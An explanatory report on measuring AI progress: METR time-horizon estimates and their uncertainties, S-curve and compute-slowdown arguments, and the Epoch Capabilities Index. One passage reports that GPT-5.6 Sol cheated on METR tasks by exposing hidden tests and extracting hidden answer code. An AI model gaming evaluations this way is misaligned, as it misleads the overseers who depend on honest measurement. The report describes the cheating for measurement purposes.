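In March METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting (METR, 2026). The software had penalised large values of β, which made every curve slightly too shallow. A strong model succeeds at most of the tasks in the suite, and a curve that falls too slowly from that high success rate reaches 50% at too long a task length, so the penalty had exaggerated the best models' horizons. Removing it lowered recent 50% horizons by up to 20% and changed older ones less.

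The table's middle column gives METR's January estimates with their 95% confidence intervals. Most of the values in the right column are rounded figures from Lee (2026), *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*.

| Model | Release | Before the correction | After the correction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 min (1.6–6.9) | 4 min |
| o1 | December 2024 | – | 40 min |
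| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 min (32–106) | – |
| o3 | April 2025 | 121 min (74–201) | – |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 min (117–480) | 3 h |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 min (170–729) | – |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | – | About 6 h |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | – | 12 h (5–66) |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | Added to the chart in May 2026 | – | At least 16 h |

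On these figures, the horizon grew 180-fold in less than three years, from four minutes to 12 hours. Errors in the human timings could not plausibly account for all of that increase. Smaller differences are much less meaningful. The intervals for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 mostly overlap, and METR's lead author wrote that it makes little sense to care whether a new model is 10% or 20% above the previous best.

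### Why the starting year matters

The doubling time depends on which models METR includes in the fit. The figures below all predate the March correction.

| Models in the fit | Original suite | Time Horizon 1.1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days, with the original values for the oldest models |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The paper's estimate of a 207-day doubling time used models up to early 2025, and adding models from later that year shortened it to 196 days. If the horizon doubles every 207 days, it grows 3.4-fold in a year. If it doubles every 131 days, it grows about sevenfold, and if every 89 days, about 17-fold.

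Fitting the trend to a longer period reduces the effect of any one unusual result, but it also mixes a slower early pace with a faster recent one, so a change of pace takes longer to show. When Kwa and colleagues fitted a line to 2024 and 2025 alone, they had only seven frontier models, so they had little confidence in the result. *How to game the METR plot* notes that the original suite also had only 14 tasks in the range from one to four hours, where the time horizons of the best 2025 models fell. The topics of those tasks were public, so a company could raise its score, perhaps unintentionally, by training on similar problems.

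The choice of tasks can substantially change the measured trend. When METR switched to a new suite of tasks, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while those for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 rose by 55% and 11%. Lower estimates for the older models and higher ones for the newer models made the trend steeper, shortening the doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131, although the models themselves had not changed. METR thinks the new tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones.

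Even so, growth is faster in every window that starts later, on both suites, so some acceleration around 2024 seems likely, though its size is uncertain. It might be temporary. The forum essay *METR Time Horizons* links it to reinforcement learning, in which developers train a model by rewarding successful attempts. Companies could increase spending on this training very quickly while it was a small part of their budgets. The essay predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once this training takes up a sizable share of those budgets.

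### Extending the line to a month of work

Kwa and colleagues asked when AI would have a horizon of one working month, or about 167 hours. They chose a month partly because new employees often need about that long to become useful. An AI with that horizon might become familiar with a project as a new colleague does.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of about one hour in February 2025. The number of doublings from there to 167 hours is

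ln(167 / 1) / ln 2 ≈ 7.4

Multiplying by the doubling time gives the date. The last column gives the horizon predicted from the same starting point for early February 2026, when Opus 4.6 came out.

| Doubling time | Time for 7.4 doublings | Month-long horizon | Prediction for February 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 207 days | About 1,530 days | Spring 2029 | 3 h |
| 131 days | About 970 days | October 2027 | 6 h |
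| 89 days | About 660 days | December 2026 | 15 h |

METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 was 12 hours. The long-run line predicted three hours, which was too low by a factor of nearly four and below the whole confidence interval, which begins at about five hours. The other two predictions fall inside the interval. People who trusted the line that METR published in March 2025 were right that growth would continue, but they underestimated it. Schrittwieser's forecast of a full eight-hour day by mid-2026 did better. The best estimate at a 50% success rate passed eight hours in February, though AI was still far from eight hours at an 80% success rate.

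This is one model on a noisy scale, and the starting value of one hour was uncertain too. But GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 had also had roughly twice the horizon predicted by the 207-day line. Kwa and colleagues gave mid-2029 as their central date for a month-long horizon, but noted that the 2024–2025 trend would move it to 2027 or even late 2026. The difference between those dates comes almost entirely from the choice of period used to fit the trend. An error in the level of the horizons matters less. If they were all ten times too long, correcting them would delay the date by 3.3 doublings, which is less than two years at 207 days each and about ten months at 89.

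Kwa and colleagues wrote that their error bars left out most of their uncertainty, which was about whether the results hold for real work and whether the trend will change. The trend could speed up if AI helps to develop better AI, or slow down because of limits on computing power. METR sees no slowdown in the data so far, so it rejects the S-curve that some of its critics prefer.

It is also unclear what a month-long horizon would mean. METR's tasks are self-contained, whereas most projects that take a person months involve other people. The January answers give the example of an AI with a three-year horizon, which might be able to replace an employee who gets regular feedback from a manager, or might be able to do the whole job alone. METR's suite contained no tasks with repeated human feedback, so it could not be used to determine which interpretation is right.

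### Why the suite ran out

To estimate the task length at which a model's success rate falls to 50%, METR needs tasks that the model fails. By early 2026 it had too few of them. Time Horizon 1.1 had 31 tasks of eight hours or more and none over 30 hours, and METR had human timings for only five of the 31. In its progress report for February, METR (2026) called even this enlarged suite nearly saturated.

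METR made about as few tasks as it could while keeping acceptable error bars, one of the METR paper's authors said in a reply to *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*. The suite was enough to show the length of tasks AI can complete growing from seconds to hours, but it had few tasks that were too hard for the models of 2026.

Opus 4.6 shows the consequences. Its confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours covers almost four doublings, which is nearly a year of progress at the fastest estimated pace and more than two years at the slowest. Lee concludes that nobody can tell whether the apparent acceleration of early 2026 was real or a statistical artefact. The estimate also moves when METR changes the analysis in ways that look minor:

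- When METR left out the tasks it had published, the horizon fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of the drop came from a few RE-Bench tasks at which Opus 4.6 did unusually well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them.
- When METR changed the model's failures on tasks under 15 minutes to successes, the horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. A better record gave a worse score because the curve expects near-certain success on very short tasks. A few slips there force it to be shallow, and a shallow curve reaches 50% later.
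- About 80% of individual human timings lie within a factor of three of the true length, by METR's estimate. The tasks with the longest recorded times are probably the ones whose times METR has overestimated most. A rough correction for this lowered the horizon by 25% to 40%.

These changes all lower the estimate, but it stays within the original interval. METR considers the choice of tasks a larger source of uncertainty than the choice of formula.

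When METR added Mythos Preview to its web page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* in May, it warned there that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. A month-long horizon is ten times that limit, so this task suite could not have confirmed one even if a model had reached it.

The problem got worse a month later, when METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same setup. In some attempts the model submitted code that exposed the hidden tests, and in another task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The result depends on how one scores those attempts.

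| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 h | 5–40 h |
| Leave the attempts out | 71 h | 13–11,400 h |
| Count it as success | Over 270 h | – |

The usual rule, which counts cheating as failure, may understate what Sol can do, since it might have solved some of the tasks honestly. Counting cheating as success credits Sol with work it didn't do. Leaving the attempts out removes all the data for several of the long tasks, and the upper end of the interval then reaches more than five years of full-time work. The highest estimate is 24 times the lowest, a gap of 4.6 doublings. Depending on the figure chosen, one could argue that AI had stalled since February or that it had already passed the one-month mark. METR calls none of the figures robust. It relied instead on other benchmark scores and the long-term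 trend, which suggested that Sol was not far ahead of earlier models.

### The longer tasks of November 2026

METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November 2026. The rest of the title says that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The new suite includes some tasks that are far longer than the old ones and some that are more open-ended.

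Faisal (2026), citing The Information, reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that task length still doubles roughly every 3.6 months, or 110 days. If a working week is 40 hours, this result lies between the two faster lines in the extrapolation. Starting from one hour in February 2025, those lines reach 19 and 76 hours in September 2026, when OpenAI began rolling out Astra, while the 207-day line reaches about six hours. A month-long horizon, or 167 hours, is another 2.1 doublings away, so at the newly reported pace it would arrive around April 2027.

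The comparison is approximate, because the new suite contains different tasks, and the previous change of suite alone had raised GPT-5's measured horizon by 55%. But Time Horizon 1.1 lacked longer tasks, so the new result is better evidence that growth continued through 2026 than anything METR could have measured with the old suite.

In January, Cotra forecast a range of about 15 to 40 hours for the end of 2026. In March, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), she guessed 100 hours or more. With six weeks of the year left, the reported figure was near the top of her January range and well short of her March guess.

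AI models did less well on the open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, describes two of them. In one, models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Reinforcement learning is easier to apply to code and mathematics, where a program can check the answer, than to a task such as choosing a research direction, where nobody may know for months whether the choice was good.

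AI research involves both kinds of work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed only 46% of its own two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided, even though the best models could by then finish some week-long tasks in METR's suite.

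## An S-curve fitted to the same data, and the case for a slowdown

In *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) found a slowdown in the same time-horizon data in which METR sees none. They say METR had tried S-curves and found that the inflection point would come far in the future. Their own fit put the inflection point on 6 June 2025, eight months before their paper appeared.

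An S-curve is steepest at its inflection point. On METR's measure, this would be when the length of tasks AI can complete, called the time horizon, grows by the most minutes per month. A logistic curve has reached half its ceiling at that point, so the horizon could almost double from there but grow no further.

They also built a model with two parts, because AI companies had improved their systems in two ways. One part represents the base model. The other represents reasoning, which means training a model to work through a problem at length before it answers. OpenAI released the first reasoning model, o1-preview, in September 2024. Multiplying the two parts gives the horizon. The authors tried several shapes for the parts, and S-curves gave by far the smallest error. The base curve reached its inflection point in November 2024, and the reasoning curve was projected to reach its own in June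 2026.

A theorem in the paper shows how S-curves could have produced METR's straight line. If several S-curves take off one after another at regular intervals, their product rises roughly exponentially until the last one flattens. By the midpoint of that last curve, the product is at least a quarter of its ceiling, so it can double at most twice more.

Suppose three components each double once a year. Their product then grows eightfold a year, which is a doubling every four months. As the components flatten one by one, growth falls to fourfold a year, then to twofold, and then stops. Someone with only a dozen noisy measurements from the first two stages could fit a straight line to them on a log scale and not notice the slowdown.

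When a fixed set of S-curves is multiplied together, the growth rate of the product can only fall, because each curve's own growth rate only falls. METR's doubling time seems to have shortened around 2024, which would require a new curve to join partway through. Reasoning may have added that curve, but if so, another breakthrough could add one more. Ge and colleagues accept this. They predict a plateau unless there is another breakthrough on the scale of reasoning, and say curve fitting can't settle whether one will come.

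### Why early data fit both shapes

Let s be the share of its ceiling that a logistic curve has reached. The exponential that matches it at the start is then higher by a factor of

1 / (1 − s)

The doubling time of the S-curve at that moment is longer than it was at the start by the same factor.

| Share of ceiling reached | Exponential divided by S-curve | Time since the 10% mark, in early doubling times |
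| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 1.11 | 0 |
| 50% | 2 | 3.2 |
| 75% | 4 | 4.8 |
| 90% | 10 | 6.3 |

METR's interval for Claude 3.7 Sonnet ran from 32 to 106 minutes, a factor of more than three, so even the twofold gap between the exponential and the S-curve at half the ceiling would fit within the error of one measurement. Data from many models helps distinguish the curves, but fitting the exponential's slope and level to that data hides part of the gap. If the early doubling time is seven months, the S-curve takes 22 months to rise from 10% of its ceiling to half, and for most of that time both curves would appear to fit the data.

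The test suite can also make progress appear to level off. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, only five of METR's 228 tasks were as long as 16 hours. If measured horizons had levelled off above that length, nobody could have told whether AI had reached a limit or the suite had too few long tasks to measure further progress.

Equal steps in task length may not be equal steps in ability either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on METR's tasks and estimated how difficult each task was for AI. Difficulty hardly rose between two-minute and 30-minute tasks, but outside that range it rose steadily with the logarithm of task length. Raising the time horizon from three minutes to 30 therefore took a much smaller gain in ability than raising it from 30 minutes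 to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. The paper's model predicted results on held-out data better than METR's.

They don't dispute the exponential growth in measured horizons, but their finding affects how to interpret it. The best models crossed the easy stretch between GPT-4 in March 2023 and o1 in December 2024. If ability had grown steadily, the horizon should have grown more slowly after that, but it kept growing at least as fast. This is some evidence against a slowdown in 2025.

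### How the S-curves did

Ge and colleagues compared their fitted curves by squaring the errors in task length, while METR fits its line to the logarithm of task length. Squaring errors in minutes gives far more weight to AI models with long horizons. On METR's original suite, Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 289 minutes and the first version of GPT-4 had one of 5.4 minutes. A curve that is 20% too high for Opus misses by 58 minutes, and a curve that gives GPT-4 twice its true horizon misses by 5.4 minutes. When these errors are squared, the Opus error counts more than 100 times as much as the GPT-4 error. If the errors were measured in logarithms before squaring, the GPT-4 error would count 14 times as much as the Opus error.

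Squaring the raw errors gives the newest models the most influence over the curve's shape, and METR has measured those models least precisely. The interval for Opus 4.5 on that suite ran from 110 to 1,268 minutes.

The authors also compared the curves in-sample, judging each by the data they had used to fit it. A model with more adjustable parameters usually fits better in such a test, and theirs had more than METR's. They acknowledge all of this and call the comparison unfair. The paper's title is much firmer than its conclusion, where they present the S-curve as a plausible alternative, not a rebuttal.

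Later measurements give a better test, because the curve's ceiling is twice the horizon at its inflection, which falls on 6 June 2025. On the original suite, METR measured horizons of 94 minutes for o3, released that April, and 109 minutes for Grok 4, released in July. The horizon on 6 June was therefore about 100 minutes, which implies a ceiling of about 200. On the larger Time Horizon 1.1 suite, interpolating between o3 and GPT-5 gives about 157 minutes for 6 June and a ceiling of about 5.2 hours.

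| Model | Task suite | 50% horizon | Horizon divided by the implied ceiling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Original | 289 min | 1.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Time Horizon 1.1 | 320 min | 1.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Time Horizon 1.1 | 12 h | 2.3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | Time Horizon 1.1 | At least 16 h | At least 3.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | About 40 h | 7.7, using the Time Horizon 1.1 ceiling |

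Opus 4.5 doesn't settle whether the S-curve holds, because its interval is wide. Opus 4.6 is stronger evidence against the curve, since even the bottom of its interval, 5.3 hours, is slightly above the curve's ceiling. The fitted curve need not pass exactly through the measurements near its inflection, but it would have to run more than twice as high as they do for its ceiling to reach the 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6. The estimates for Mythos and Astra are higher still, and the single S-curve no longer fits the data.

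The model with two parts has to be tested on later data, because its projection stayed close to METR's exponential until about July 2026, when METR's 207-day line was at about five hours. By then the reasoning curve had just passed its midpoint, so it could not double again, and the base curve was well past its midpoint and had even less room to grow. That puts the model's ceiling below 20 hours, which is half the working week that Faisal reports for recent models. This evidence is weaker than that against the single curve, because Faisal's figure comes from a press account and a different suite of tasks.

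METR's original line was also well below these measurements, and in September 2026 it was barely above the S-curve's ceiling. But the S-curve was wrong about the direction in which the pace would change, too. It requires growth to slow every month after its inflection, while the reported doubling time has halved since METR drew its line, to about 3.6 months.

None of this rules out an S-curve with a higher ceiling. If the ceiling were 1,000 hours, AI with a 40-hour horizon would be at 4% of it, and the curve would still look exponential. Ge and colleagues mainly wanted to show that exponential forecasts are fragile, and that point holds even though their fits failed.

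Scott Alexander also reports in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* that the single curve failed, because the next model to appear landed above it. He compares the paper to official forecasts of solar power, which kept predicting that growth was about to level off. He argues that although everyone agrees growth must stop eventually, this is no reason to think it is stopping now.

For someone who knows nothing about what drives a trend, he recommends Lindy's law, the rule of thumb that a process will probably last about as long again as it already has. He dates the current era of AI to 2019, seven years ago, and gives a 22% chance that the trend will end within two years. The figure comes from a simple formula, in which a trend that has lasted a years has this chance of lasting at least b more:

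a / (a + b) = 7 / (7 + 2) ≈ 78%

The answer depends heavily on the starting date. Alexander says to count from the last time the trend changed. If METR's trend changed pace in 2024, the present pace has lasted two years, and the same formula gives a 50% chance that it will end within the next two. A better estimate requires looking at what drives the growth.

### If computing power grows more slowly

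Developers have made AI more capable partly by training it with more computing power, or compute. The compute used to train frontier models doubled every five to six months from 2010 to 2024, or grew four- to fivefold a year, according to *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026). The amount of compute a dollar buys has grown much more slowly, doubling about every 15 months by Moravec's and Kurzweil's figures. To sustain that growth in training compute, spending on the largest training run has to grow two- to threefold every year, which would turn a $1 billion run into a $100 billion run in four to six years.

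Few companies could pay that. Even a developer with the money for ten times as many chips may be unable to buy them or find the electricity to run them, because chip factories and power stations take years to build.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, worked out what slower growth in compute would do to METR's trend. In their model, the horizon Y depends on training compute C multiplied by the quality of the algorithms A:

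Y = F(A · C)

Researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, which also take compute. If compute grows more slowly, algorithms therefore improve more slowly too. Since the horizon and compute both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, the model reduces to a simple rule:

growth rate of Y = c · growth rate of compute

The constant c comes from past data. If compute grows half as fast, so does the horizon, and a doubling time of seven months becomes 14 months.

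They checked part of the model on two families of language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members differ in compute but share the same algorithms. After allowing for differences between families and benchmarks, a single slope relating the logarithm of compute to the logarithm of the horizon explained about 91% of the remaining variation. The points levelled off somewhat at the top, partly because of how developers had trained the largest models, and correcting for this raised the figure to 95%. They don't consider the test decisive, since it covers only two families and most of the horizons were inferred from other benchmarks.

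They then applied the rule to OpenAI's projections of its spending, in which compute grows at about the historical rate until 2028 and more slowly afterwards. A month-long horizon at 50% reliability then arrives in 2033, instead of 2029 under the simple trend. At 80% reliability the delay is seven years, because the 80% horizon is shorter to begin with and more of its growth has to happen after the slowdown.

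Those dates are based on the old seven-month doubling time. At the pace reported in November 2026, AI would reach a month-long horizon at 50% reliability before the projected slowdown begins, so the slowdown would delay only longer horizons, or a month-long horizon at higher reliability.

The size of the delay also depends on whether algorithms need more compute to improve. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses an estimate that better algorithms caused 46% of the growth in horizons and more compute caused the other 54%. If algorithms kept improving at their old pace while compute grew half as fast, horizons would grow at 73% of the old rate (46% plus half of 54%). A seven-month doubling time would become about ten months rather than 14. Kwa and colleagues expect something in between, with limits on compute slowing the trend somewhat and more investment in algorithms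 making up part of the difference.

The rule in Whitfill and colleagues also assumes that a shortage of researchers does not limit algorithmic progress. They briefly consider adding research labour to the model, and find that the rule still holds if labour and compute slow down together. But if AI did more of the research itself, labour might not slow down with compute. Kwa and colleagues thought AI R&D would likely be substantially automated once horizons reached tens of hours, and horizons have reportedly now reached that length.

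There is some evidence of this from one company. METR investigated Anthropic in autumn 2026 and found that Anthropic's models were improving faster than before. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, attributed most of it to AI, and saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks ahead. If progress were strictly proportional to compute, it could not have accelerated in this way. But METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check how strong the case is.

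### The rising price of hard tasks

Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, expects a slowdown for a different reason. Much of the recent progress has come from reinforcement learning. In *How well does RL scale?* (2025), he argues that most of its benefit comes from teaching models to make good use of longer chains of thought. When the length of the answer is fixed, the improvement is much smaller. A developer pays for training once, but someone has to pay for the thinking every time the model runs, so a task that takes ten times as much thinking costs about ten times as much each time.

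In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Ord said that the era of everyone having access to the same AI was over, because OpenAI was introducing a tier that cost ten times as much. Companies can sell a model's extra thinking to customers in this way, or use it inside the lab to train the next model. In *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (2025), Ord writes that the consequences depend crucially on which use dominates.

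In February 2026, Ord wrote in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* that he expected perhaps a little slowing that year and "appreciable slowing in 2027+". He estimated that compute for reinforcement learning could still grow about tenfold before it matched compute for pre-training, the initial training on large amounts of text. If pre-training uses 1 unit of compute and reinforcement learning 0.1, that tenfold increase raises the total only from 1.1 to 2. The next one raises it to 11. Ord thought companies had enough compute for that step too, but each further one would multiply the total by about ten.

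One reply is that customers will pay more for longer tasks because the results are worth more. A skilled person paid $150 an hour costs $6,000 for a working week, so an AI that does the same work for $1,000 is still much cheaper. Companies seem willing to pay. OpenAI reports that in October 2026 its median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI agents a day at list prices, 62% more than in September.

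The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes an experiment in which METR had six AI models try to speed up the training of a small language model, with up to $10,000 to spend per run. Volunteers had already made this training more than 20 times faster, and METR estimated very roughly that each further 1% improvement cost $2,500 in human work. The AI models gave more improvement for the money than people did only on budgets up to between $0 and $3,300, depending on the model. The newer GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 gained about 1% and 1.5%, while the older GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 made no real progress.

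The fast growth METR measured in 2026 doesn't contradict Ord, who expected most of the slowdown to come later. Continued growth in 2027 might not settle the question either. He pointed out that higher spending on each run could keep METR's horizons rising, and that a benchmark that ignores cost might barely show the problem.

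## The Epoch Capabilities Index and a test of eight curves

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines 41 benchmarks on one scale, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. Because Epoch AI keeps adding harder benchmarks to that scale, the index can stay useful longer than a single suite of tasks such as METR's. Epoch AI has also used the index to test which kind of curve best predicts later scores, a test that neither METR nor its S-curve critics had run.

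### From many tests to one scale

The method, item response theory, comes from school exams. A pupil of ability θ answers a question correctly with probability

P = σ(a(θ − b))

Here σ is the S-shaped function from METR's formula, b is the question's difficulty and a is its discrimination, meaning how sharply the question separates stronger pupils from weaker ones. A pupil whose ability equals the question's difficulty has a 50% chance of success. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the index applies this formula to whole benchmarks instead of single questions, so P becomes a model's predicted score on a benchmark.

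In METR's version, ability is the logarithm of the time horizon and difficulty is the logarithm of task length. Epoch AI infers difficulty from the scores rather than by timing people, using models that were given more than one test.

Suppose three models took two tests between them:

| Model | Old, easy test | New, hard test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 50% | – |
| B | 88% | 12% |
| C | – | 50% |

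Assume that both tests have a discrimination of 1. Rearranging the formula gives

ln(P / (1 − P)) = θ − b

The left side is 0 for a score of 50%, about 2 for 88% and about −2 for 12%. The zero point is arbitrary, so we can set the old test's difficulty to 0. Model A then has ability 0 and model B has ability 2. B scored 12% on the new test, so 2 − b = −2 and the new test has difficulty 4. Model C scored 50% on it, so C has ability 4. A and C never took the same test, yet the formula predicts A would score about 2% on the new one and C about 98% on the old one.

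The comparison depends entirely on B. If B had scored 20% on the new test, C's estimated ability would be 3.4 instead of 4. The assumption about discrimination matters even more. If the new test's discrimination were 0.5, the estimate would be 6, and the four scores aren't enough to determine which value is right. Another model that took both tests would solve this, because it would add two scores and only one unknown.

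*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method using 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. Epoch AI now includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%, because a score near 0% or 100% is little help in estimating how far the model's ability is from the benchmark's difficulty.

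### What one point means

Epoch AI sets the scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from June 2024, and 150 to GPT-5. Every other score is relative to those two, so a score is meaningful only in comparison with others. If A and C in the example were those models, B would score 140.

On a particular benchmark, however, each point multiplies the odds of success by a fixed factor, e^a, where a is the benchmark's discrimination. ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, and WeirdML, which tests whether a model can write machine learning code, have the same difficulty of 145.4 on the scale, but their discriminations are 0.21 and 0.08. Going from an expected score of 20% to one of 80% takes about 13 points on ARC-AGI and 35 on WeirdML. If the frontier gained a steady 14 points a year, that would take 11 months on ARC-AGI and two and a half years on WeirdML. A sudden leap on one benchmark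 may therefore reflect steady progress on a test with a steep curve.

The reverse calculation, from a benchmark gain to ECI points, is just as sensitive to the steepness of the benchmark's curve. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 69.9% on the programming benchmark FrontierSWE v2, up from 56.3% for Fable 5.1. That gain would correspond to about 3 ECI points if the benchmark's curve were as steep as ARC-AGI's, and about 7 if it were as shallow as WeirdML's.

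Epoch AI calls the scale linear, meaning that a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. The forum post *General capability* disputes this by comparing the index to IQ, where a rise from 85 to 100 need not represent the same increase in intelligence as a rise from 115 to 130, because the intervals come from the statistician's assumptions.

The formula itself supports the objection. Define A = e^θ and B = e^b, and the odds of success become

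P / (1 − P) = (A / B)^a

This version predicts the same score for every model on every benchmark, but when θ rises linearly, A grows exponentially. No benchmark result could show which of the two is the true measure of ability, so "AI progress is linear" and "AI progress is exponential" can describe the same data. When Epoch AI launched the index, 5 points corresponded roughly to one doubling of METR's time horizon. A rise of 14 points a year would then be 2.8 doublings, or one doubling every 4.3 months.

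A claim that progress abruptly changed pace is easier to defend than a claim about the shape of its curve. If progress abruptly doubles in speed on some date, it also doubles in speed on that date on any other scale that smoothly stretches the first. But a different scale can straighten a gradual bend or bend it the other way.

### The record scores

Epoch AI published the scores below in September 2026, except the one in the last row, which it added after GPT-6 Astra came out. The two models that fix the scale have no interval.

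| Record-setting model | Release | ECI | 90% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8–130.1 |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 126.5 | 122.1–128.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130 | Fixed |
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 136.6 | 133.0–138.0 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9–143.7 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 147.1 | 145.3–148.5 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | Fixed |
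| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 153.1 | 151.3–155.1 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | March 2026 | 158.6 | 156.1–161.2 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3–165.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 167 | – |

An earlier edition gave GPT-4 a score of 125.8. Epoch AI fits all models and benchmarks together, so a new result can slightly change an old model's score.

The highest score on the index hardly rose in the year after GPT-4. From September 2024 it rose by 14 points a year, and the 17-point rise from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra works out to almost 16 points a year. The interval for Fable 5's score is more than six points wide, or about five months of progress at that pace, so a gap of a point or two between rival models is weak evidence that one is more capable.

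A single number also hides what a model is good at. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better on SWE-bench Verified than their overall ability predicted, and worse on GeoBench, which involves images. Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. The index doesn't measure speed or price, so it would miss the rising cost that worries Ord. It also covers only models whose scores Epoch AI can obtain, whereas Anthropic's version includes Anthropic's unreleased models.

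### Eight curves

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) fitted eight curves to four measures of AI capability. One measure was the ECI, extended back to GPT-3.5 in March 2022. Another was the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon. The other two were indices built for the paper using item response theory. The first combined individual mathematics questions from several tests, including competition problems and the much harder FrontierMath. The second used only results from WeirdML V2.

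The table lists the curves from slowest to fastest implied growth. Here y is the measure, t is time in years, and the other letters are constants.

| Curve | Formula | What happens to the pace |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Global linear | y = a + b·t | Constant |
| Reasoning split | Two separate lines | One pace for reasoning models, another for the rest |
| Piecewise linear | A line with at most one bend | May change once |
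| Log-augmented linear | y = a + t(b + c·ln t) | Rises with the logarithm of time |
| Quadratic | y = a + b·t + c·t² | Rises by the same amount every year |
| Power law | y = a + b(t + t0)^p, with p > 1 | Rises as a power of time |
| Exponential | y = a + b·e^(c·t) | Rises by the same factor every year |
| Hyperbolic | y = a + b / (t0 − t) | Becomes infinite at time t0 |

On the logarithm of the time horizon, a straight line means exponential growth in hours, and the exponential curve means superexponential growth.

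Unlike Ge and colleagues, Epoch AI judged each curve by its forecasts. For the ECI, it fitted the curves to the scores of models released up to June 2024 and compared the forecasts with later models' scores. It then added the next model, refitted the curves and made new forecasts, repeating these steps until it reached the end of the data. This is called an expanding-window test, and each forecast in it uses only earlier data.

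The researchers measured the errors over several periods of up to a year, but had decided beforehand that six months would count most, because a shorter period would hardly test a forecast and a longer one would leave too few cases.

They also repeated the analysis with different versions of the data. One used only models that had set a record, and another used every main numbered release from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Two more gave the frontier a value for every day. In one of these, they drew a straight line between successive records, so that a company couldn't appear to speed up by releasing models more often. The main conclusions held in all four.

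The ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index all showed strong evidence that progress had accelerated since 2023. Fitting separate trends to reasoning models and other models gave the best forecasts of the three measures overall. Reasoning models started with a jump in ability and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. In Epoch AI's September figures, reasoning models gained 14 ECI points a year and the others gained 6.

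Progress on WeirdML did not accelerate, and a single straight line predicted it best. This benchmark gives a model five attempts to submit working code and doesn't allow outside tools. AI companies have not focused their recent reinforcement learning on such conditions, which may explain the steady pace. But the data include only about a year of models released before reasoning models, so the statistical test could easily have missed a change in pace.

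The three measures that accelerated rely heavily on mathematics and programming, which suit reinforcement learning and where AI companies have worked hard to improve their models. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up in the same way on tasks whose answers are harder to check. The measures are also not independent, because FrontierMath contributes to both the ECI and the mathematics index. Acceleration in three of the four measures is therefore weaker evidence than three independent results would be.

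### Why several curves did nearly as well

For any one measure, several of the accelerating curves forecast almost as accurately as the reasoning split. To find them, the researchers removed a single observation, or a tenth of the daily data, and ranked the curves again. They counted a curve among the best if it ranked above the original top curve in at least 5% of these trials.

Six months is too short to separate such curves. Suppose that progress now runs at 14 points a year. It could continue along a straight line, follow a quadratic that speeds up gently, or follow a hyperbola that becomes infinite in ten years:

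| Time from now | Linear: 14t | Quadratic: 14t + 1.4t² | Hyperbolic: 1400/(10 − t) − 140 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
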